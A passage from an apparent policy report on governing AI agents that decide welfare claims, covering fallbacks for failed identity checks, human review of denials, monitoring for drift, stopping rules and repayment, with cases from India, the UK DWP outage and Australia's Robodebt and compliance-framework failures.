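The gradual rollout gave officials time to adjust, but many still opposed the cards. In 2013, the state nearly dropped them after overwhelmingly negative feedback from local officials. It kept them after seeing the results of the experiment, which showed, among other things, that at least 90% of beneficiaries in both programmes preferred the new system.

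Jharkhand's compulsory check, by contrast, cut nearly 300,000 people off from their rations without reducing theft. The overrides may not explain the difference, because Andhra Pradesh also changed who handed out the money, paid for successful delivery, introduced the cards over several years and provided cash instead of grain, any of which could have protected people. To isolate the effect of an override, a state would have to introduce the same fingerprint check at every office and let officials overrule it at a randomly chosen half of them.

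Even a strong fallback does not prevent every loss. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a later survey in Krishna, the state's richest district, where village revenue officers could approve a transaction when the technology failed. About 2% of beneficiaries still reported that they had lost rations because of a technical failure, though according to the survey, staff resolved these problems quickly. The change to the new system also temporarily stopped 5% of pensions.

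### Madhya Pradesh's yearly check

Another state, Madhya Pradesh, planned to take fingerprint checks away from ration dealers. Kotwal and Ramaswami explain that agencies with no connection to the dealers would have checked each household's fingerprints once a year and given it bar-coded coupons to exchange for grain. The agencies' commission would have depended on how many people they served, so they would have had a reason to keep trying when a scan failed. The state abandoned the plan just before launch, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

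Checking less often does not by itself reduce the loss. If a monthly check wrongly rejects 2% of people each time, recipients as a group lose 2% of their rations over a year. If a yearly check wrongly rejects 2% and they lose all twelve months, the total loss is the same but falls on far fewer people. A yearly check helps because staff can run it well before the coupons start and visit the people who failed. If they correct three-quarters of the wrongful rejections in time, the loss drops to 0.5%.

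A family could have lost the coupons or sold them in a bad month. A dealer could also have taken a coupon for 10 kilograms and handed over eight, but a fingerprint check does not prevent this either.

### Choosing between fallbacks

An agency that uses an AI agent has five main options:

| Option | Main cost | Opening for fraud | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override by an official, with a later audit | Staff time and the audit | Officials approve friends or sell approvals | Officials fear blame and never use it |
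| Another proof of identity | A second system and people to run it | Impostors attack the weaker proof | It needs the same phone or database as the first |
| Payment while a dispute is open | Money paid to people who lose | Ineligible people appeal to gain a few weeks | Most wrongly refused people never appeal |
| Provisional approval | Money paid to people who turn out to be ineligible | Short claims under false names | Honest people end up in debt |
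| Agent may approve, but a person decides every proposed denial | Reviewers' time | Applicants learn which answers the agent accepts | Reviewers defer to the agent, or cases pile up |

Overrides suit identity checks because most of the people who fail them are genuine. The stricter face-check threshold described earlier would reject about 4,000 genuine applicants and 99 of the 100 impostors, so about 98% of the people it rejects would be genuine. Overriding every failure would let in all 99 impostors, so the official should first check other evidence, such as a rent book, or call the applicant's employer. The agency can then audit a random sample of overrides, along with those of any official who approves far more than her colleagues. It should also call any official who has never approved one.

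Paying people while they appeal is fairly cheap, but it reaches few people. In the running example, 980 people appeal and 700 of them win. If appeals take eight weeks and the benefit is $50 a week, paying everyone in the meantime costs $392,000, of which $112,000 goes to people who lose. But the agency wrongly refused 7,000 people, and 6,300 of them never appealed. Paying during appeals would probably encourage more of them to appeal, along with some people who have no case.

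Provisional approval would reach many more people but cost much more. Suppose the agency gave eight weeks of payments to all 20,000 people it refused for missing evidence, while they looked for their documents. That would cost $8 million, of which $6 million would go to people who were not entitled. Only 25% of these refusals were wrong, which is the break-even point if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment. It therefore makes more sense to approve provisionally only those who have supplied some evidence, such as one payslip out of two. The agency should also promise not to reclaim the money from anyone who answered its questions honestly. Otherwise, cautious people may refuse the help, and others may be left with debts they cannot pay.

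### Sending every proposed denial to a person

The last option in the table sounds the safest. NACHC's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, which advises American Medicaid agencies and their software suppliers, recommends banning fully automated denials, giving reviewers access to the underlying information and the authority to override the software, and never treating missing data as grounds for refusal. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't show that reviewers catch mistakes.

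Michigan's experience suggests that human reviewers often don't catch a computer's mistakes. The state reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases that its computer had started and staff had then handled. But reviewers don't always defer to a machine. In Texas, physicians approved 22 of every 38 Medicare requests that had failed WISeR's first check. They may have found it easier to disagree because the requests reached them as not yet approved, whereas Michigan's investigators were looking at people the computer had already marked as suspects. Neither case shows what the reviewers would have decided without the machine.

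Lack of time can have the same effect as deference. Reviewing 35,000 proposed denials for 20 minutes each takes about 11,700 hours a year, or seven full-time staff. At five minutes each, two people could do it, but they would have little time to phone the cleaner's employer. Many systems also make agreement easier, for example by letting reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but requiring a written explanation for an approval. An agency could reverse this by requiring reviewers who confirm a refusal to write down which fact rules the person out.

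The agency can measure whether review works by planting wrong denials among the real ones. It takes files of people known to be entitled, adds a plausible refusal by the agent to each, and counts how many the reviewers overturn. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which files are tests, and the system must block any letter that a test file would trigger.

Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted denials, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If 7,000 of the agent's 35,000 proposed denials are wrong, reviewers would prevent 4,200 wrongful refusals and let 2,800 through. The exclusion rate would fall from 10% to 4%. But this assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. If every planted file contains the payslip needed to correct the denial, the test won't show how reviewers handle cases where the applicant still has the payslip at home.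 If 4,000 of the 7,000 errors involve documents that applicants still have, and reviewers only read files, they would catch 60% of the other 3,000, and the exclusion rate would be 7.4%. Some planted cases should therefore include a tester who can supply the document when a reviewer phones.

A reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error, so the agency also needs to audit her approvals. To find out whether deference or haste is the bigger problem, it can vary both at random. With 200 planted files in each group, the share caught might be:

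| Time per file | Reviewer sees the agent's recommendation | Reviewer does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 60% | 85% |

In this example, reviewers with 20 minutes catch far more errors when they can't see the agent's recommendation. The agency should therefore have them record their own decision before they see the agent's. With five minutes, reviewers would still miss half the errors if the recommendation were hidden, so the agency would also need more reviewers.

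Waiting for a reviewer can itself exclude people. The agency could set a deadline of, say, two weeks, after which the agent starts provisional payments on any claim that no reviewer has decided.

### When every online route fails

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected a cyberattack on the night of 26 November 2026 and took its online services down, closing all online routes at once. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online journals, which they use to report changes and read messages. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI, citing the speed and nature of the activity.

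Most people already on benefits continued to receive their money, because the department's regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, did not require them to log in. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a timeline of press coverage, cites insiders who said the payments due on the Friday after the attack had been sent earlier in the week, so their arrival is weak evidence that the attack left regular payments unaffected. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of Corrina Roche, a carer whose Universal Credit did not arrive that Friday and who faced overdraft charges and mortgage penalties. A small proportion of payments go wrong on any day, so her case may have had another cause.

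People who needed to make a claim or report a change had a harder time. In its first notice, on Friday morning, DWP (2026) told them to try again later and gave no other way to do so. It moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines on Monday. The Universal Credit helpline's listed hours are Monday to Friday, 8am to 6pm, so a claimant who ran into trouble on Friday evening could not call it until after the weekend. If each of the 600 took 40 calls a day, they could speak to 24,000 people a day, or 0.3% of Universal Credit claimants.

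The phone route also depended on the department's internal systems, which came back on Friday, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026). Without them, staff could have done little more than write down names. Universal Credit came back on 2 December, after six days, but online services for pensions and the main disability benefit were still down.

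The department promised not to penalise anyone for missing an appointment or a report because of the attack. It also said that nobody would lose money over things they could not do during the outage (Peters, 2026, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*). The second promise will be hard to keep for some disabled people. Claimants can ask for most benefits to be backdated, but not Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance (Citizens Advice, *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*). People could still claim these by phone, but anyone who could not get through might lose money for each day of delay. Citizens Advice suggests that people try every day and note when they called and how long they waited, which leaves claimants to prove that the system failed them.

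An agency could remove that burden by backdating claims automatically, so nobody would have to examine a diary of failed calls. The invented agency receives about 1,640 applications in an average six days. Six days of benefit at $50 a week is about $43, so backdating that many claims would cost about $70,000. Even backdating by six days for everyone who applied in the following month would cost only about $360,000.

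An agency preparing for an outage also needs a recent offline copy of the payment list, paper forms that staff can date-stamp, and authority for local offices to make small emergency payments. It should decide in advance who will answer the phones at weekends. During an earlier surge in calls, some Universal Credit applicants got an engaged tone or waited for hours, and the department responded by having staff ring claimants instead, according to its press release *Don’t call us*. That spares people the queue, but only if the agency can still see who has applied.

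An agency that has given most of its claims work to an AI agent would have fewer experienced people to move to the phones. It could keep its staff's skills up by having them process 100 real claims every few months with the agent switched off.

### What to record

UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records that on 1 December the MP Steve Darling asked how many payments DWP had missed each day since the attack, broken down by type. An agency should be able to answer that kind of question about any fallback, and to say how many people needed it, tried it, and got their benefit through it, and how long they waited.

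Of the 4,000 genuine applicants who fail the invented agency's stricter face check, about 2,800 are entitled to the benefit. Suppose none of them can get past the check, and the fallback produces these results:

| Stage | People | Share of those who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the fallback | 2,800 | 100% |
| Tried it | 1,700 | 61% |
| Got the benefit through it | 1,500 | 54% |
| Got it within a week | 1,000 | 36% |

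The fallback's own records would show a success rate of 88% (1,500 of 1,700), because they include only people who tried it. To estimate how many people needed it, the agency has to start from failures on the main route and follow up a random sample to see who was entitled. It should also measure waiting times for everyone who needed the fallback. An average based only on the 1,500 who succeeded would leave out everyone still waiting, and it would fall if the people facing the longest waits gave up.

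The agency should also phone some of the 1,100 people who never tried the fallback and ask why. If they had not heard of it, the agency needs to change the message on the screen. If they could not reach the office, the agency may need to offer evening hours or home visits. If they feared that asking for help would look like an admission of fraud, the agency should reword its rejection notice.

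## Monitoring after launch, stopping the system and repaying losses

An agent that met its 3% limit at launch may exceed it six months later. This is drift, a change in a system's error rate because the model, the data, the rules or the applicants have changed. It can happen even if nobody touches the software. In Australia, unemployed people can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" impose a penalty. Parliament changed this to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. But the computer went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the last failure, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By July 2024, the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments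 of 964 people.

Both agencies involved had quality checks, but the checks missed the fault because staff assumed the automation still matched the law. Test cases would have missed it too, unless somebody had updated the expected answers when the law changed.

### Launching in stages

The invented agency receives about 1,920 applications a week. It could start by having the agent decide claims alongside caseworkers, with only the caseworkers' decisions taking effect. It could then give the agent a random 10% of claims for eight weeks, then half, then nearly all. In those eight weeks the agent would decide about 1,540 claims. If its denial rate differed from the caseworkers' by more than about 2.4 percentage points, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

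Assigning individual claims at random can hide some kinds of harm. If the agent's letters confuse people, their calls lengthen the phone queue for everyone, including the comparison group. Introducing the agent at randomly chosen offices avoids this if each office answers its own calls. But with only 20 offices, a factory closure near one of them could distort the comparison, so the agency would also need each office's figures from before the launch.

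The agency should permanently leave about 5% of claims with caseworkers as a comparison group. But if caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of entitled people and the agent wrongly refuses 3%, caseworkers will wrongly refuse about 245 more people a year than the agent would have. The agency can avoid most of this harm by recording each caseworker's decision, then having the agent check the refusals before any letters go out.

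### What each signal can detect

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases | A change in the model, prompt or rules | The same day | Changes in applicants |
| Drop-outs at each step | A confusing question or a broken upload page | Days | Whether the people who left were entitled |
| Fallback use | A failing identity check | Days | People who don't know about the fallback |
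| Denial rate | A fault that refuses many more people | A week if large, a month or more if small | Changes in who is refused |
| Returns after closure | People wrongly cut off | One to three months | People who never come back |
| Denial audit | Refusals that were actually wrong | A month or more | People who never received a formal denial |

Amanda Renteria of Code for America told Axios that states should watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which could mean that an AI system needs correcting. An agency can use fast signals like this one to decide where to send its auditors, but not to prove that refusals were wrong.

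The agency should rerun the fixed cases whenever it changes the model, prompt, data source or rules. It should also run them every night, because a supplier can change a model without announcing it, as the shifting results in *Confidently Wrong* suggest. At that paper's price of two cents a case, 500 cases would cost $10, though a complete agent that reads documents would cost more. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the previous version available so the agency can go back to it.

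Repairs need the same tests as upgrades. Two earlier faults in the Australian system kept 1,165 people in its penalty stage for too long. Staff found the first in April 2020, but the department did not release the fixes until August and September 2023. The fixes then caused a new fault, which imposed 99 wrongful penalties on 73 people before staff found it in February 2024.

### Checking every week without constant false alarms

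Suppose the agency tests for a change every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

A control chart reduces this problem by plotting the weekly figure between two widely spaced limits. If the agent normally refuses 30% of 1,920 claims a week, the usual limits are:

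30% ± 3 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,920) = 26.9% and 33.1%

Chance alone would push the rate outside these limits in about 0.27% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 13%. If the true denial rate rose to 35%, the chart would almost certainly show it in the first week. A rise to 32% would take an average of about seven weeks to detect. Real denial rates also vary with holidays and seasonal layoffs, so the agency should check these limits against its own past figures and widen them if necessary.

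Adding up small excesses detects a modest rise sooner. The agency could add each week's excess over 31% to a running total, subtract any shortfall without letting the total go below zero, and raise the alarm when the total exceeds 2.7 points. If the rate is 32.0%, 31.8% and 32.6% in three successive weeks, the total goes from 1.0 to 1.8 to 3.4 and triggers the alarm, even though no single week exceeded 33.1%. This method would detect a lasting rise to 32% in three or four weeks on average, with about the same risk of a false alarm as the chart's upper limit.

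For the denial audit, the agency can use a sequential test, which stays valid however often anyone looks at the results. Under the 3% limit on exclusion, no more than 7% of the agent's 30,000 refusals could be wrong. The agency starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each audited refusal, comparing the 7% limit with a worrying rate of, say, 14%:

If the refusal was wrong, multiply the score by 14% ÷ 7% = 2

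If it was right, multiply the score by 86% ÷ 93% ≈ 0.925

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the agent has broken the limit. If the agent has kept to the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore raise the alarm at 20 with no more than a 5% risk of a false one, even if it checks the score every day for years. With 25 audits a week, the results might be:

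| Week | Refusals found wrong | Score at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 42 |

A long good period makes this test slow to detect a later fault. After 300 audits with only six wrong refusals, the score would be less than a hundred-millionth, and it could take many months to climb back. The agency should therefore reset the score to 1 every quarter. Each reset brings a new risk of a false alarm, so the agency should also raise the threshold from 20 to 80 to keep the risk over the year at 5%.

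### Changes that the totals hide

The overall denial rate can stay steady while the agent wrongly refuses more people. Suppose an update makes the agent refuse 2,000 more entitled people a year and approve 2,000 more ineligible ones. It still refuses 30% of applicants, but the exclusion rate rises from 3% to 5.9%. If all 2,000 newly refused people are among 8,000 applicants with irregular pay, and nothing else changes for that group, its denial rate will rise from 30% to 55%. A separate chart for the group would show this within a week. The agency should also chart each reason for refusal, since a rise in refusals for "missing evidence" can offset a fall in refusals for "income above the limit".

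Enrolment may fall for legitimate reasons, such as people finding harvest work, moving away or losing their entitlement because the law changed. If approvals fall just as much among the claims left with caseworkers, the agent is probably not responsible. Total enrolment can also conceal much of the harm, as it did in Indiana, where a recession was pushing enrolment up while automation was pushing it down.

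### Deciding in advance when to stop

Outside lawyers warned Australia's employment department in September 2023 that the cancellations might be unlawful, while advising it on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the 985 unlawful cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 came after the first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is unsure whether the department should have paused them in September, but says it knew enough to do so by March. An earlier pause seems justified, because the department could have reversed it within days, while each cancellation cost someone at least four weeks' income.

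A written stopping rule makes such delays less likely. The invented agency's agent could stop issuing refusals if any of these happened:

- The audit score passes its threshold.
- The denial rate leaves its limits, and nobody can explain why within two working days.
- The agent fails a test case that every version must pass, such as a clear medical exemption.
- A lawyer advises that a rule it applies is probably unlawful.

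A duty officer outside the team that runs the agent should be able to stop it without permission from anyone, including the supplier and managers with savings targets. The agency should also rehearse the stop, because a single switch may not stop every process that can lead to a refusal. After the July pause in Australia, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a separate provision, and the department did not pause those cancellations until September.

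On the day the agency stops the system, people already receiving the benefit should continue to receive it. If the fault affects only refusals, the agent can keep approving claims while caseworkers decide the roughly 580 a week that it would have refused. At 20 minutes each, that would take about five full-time staff. If the fault could affect approvals too, the agency should go back to the previous version or let caseworkers decide every claim.

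Before restarting the agent, the agency should identify the cause, add cases that reproduce it to the test set, and run the repaired agent without letting it issue decisions. Auditors should then check a random sample of the refusals it would have made, and someone outside the team should approve the restart. DEWR, the Australian department, set a less specific condition. In its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the secretary promised to resume paused powers only once "satisfied" that decisions and computer systems would operate as intended and within the law.

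DEWR restarted two of the paused powers on 26 October 2026, including the one used for the 45 late cancellations, and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objects that the department has not adequately shown how it will prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. The centre says there were more than 80,000 cancellations under the returning rules in a single year before the pause.

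### Finding and repaying everyone affected

Stopping the agent protects later applicants but doesn't help people it has already refused. Suppose an auditor finds that a new version treated twice-monthly pay as fortnightly, which overstated people's incomes for three weeks. With good logs, the agency can list every decision by that version that used a twice-monthly payslip and recalculate the income. It should search approvals as well as refusals, because some of the people approved will have received too little. Without logs, it would have to reinvestigate about 1,700 refusals and even more approvals.

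For each decision, the log should include:

- the documents and database records the agent used, as they were at the time
- the facts it took from them, such as the amount and frequency of pay
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the rules
- the rule it applied, the reason it gave and the letter it sent
- the name of anyone who reviewed the decision, and what they changed.

Logging the extracted facts matters because a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect what determined that answer. Logs also help individual claimants. Stewart proposes a right to rerun an automated decision with different facts and see whether the result changes. Rerunning an old decision would require the original version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, so the agency should arrange access to it for at least as long as people can challenge the decision.

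Once it has the list, the agency should reopen every case without waiting for an appeal, restore the benefit, pay the arrears and cover any direct costs, such as overdraft fees. If the fault led to fraud accusations, it must also delete the findings, return any money it seized and tell every organisation it had informed. It should remove the false findings from the data it uses to train fraud models, or the next model will learn from them. Michigan's review of its MiDAS cases shows that an agency can reopen tens of thousands of findings that nobody appealed.

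Australia's repair of the 964 cases was slow and incomplete. The department first wrote to those affected in June 2025, eleven months after it stopped the cancellations. By December it had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That is an average of about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of the basic payment. People who had borrowed money or paid penalties because of the cancellation had to claim those losses separately.

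The department offered immediate compensation only to people whose payments would have continued if an official had properly considered their circumstances. This has some logic, since a person who would lawfully have lost the money anyway is no worse off financially. But nobody can know what an official would have decided years earlier, and people who disagreed with the result had to find old evidence themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair because the error was the government's. Those affected were often badly placed to gather evidence. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of people using the employment service, and 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

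For later claims, DEWR is using its own records to find people likely to qualify. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply. People without an invitation can also apply. This is better than waiting for people to come forward, but those affected still have to make the claim themselves.

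### Robodebt

In Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme, officials disregarded warnings for years. The scheme looked for past overpayments by averaging people's incomes over time, as Michigan's MiDAS did, so people who had worked for only part of a year could appear to have hidden earnings while they claimed benefits. The government could then demand that they repay money they had been entitled to.

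The first clear warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers told the social services department that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a legal magazine. There is no evidence that anyone passed this on at the time to the department developing the scheme. A pilot began in April 2015, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that in cases going back to 2016, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals was not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in 114. We can't tell from these figures what share of all the debts were wrong, but 431 decisions against the same method should have been enough to stop it.

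The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, five years after the legal advice. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count, more than 500,000 victims.

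Some officials already knew about Robodebt's legal problem, so better statistics would not have been enough to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the problem from coming to light. It recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that significant tribunal rulings reach the head of the social services department, and that the department finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. This last recommendation did not apply to the employment department, which later took six months to finalise its advice on the unlawful cancellations.

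Compensation has taken even longer. The first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This is in addition to the refunded and cancelled debts. Legal and administrative costs bring the new settlement to as much as A$548.5 million. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

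About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, according to SBS, which averages A$3,800 each. These claimants are less than a third of the people against whom the government raised debts, although some of those people may not have been eligible. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register by 6 March 2026 to claim compensation, and late registration closed on 15 May. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment of their losses will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.
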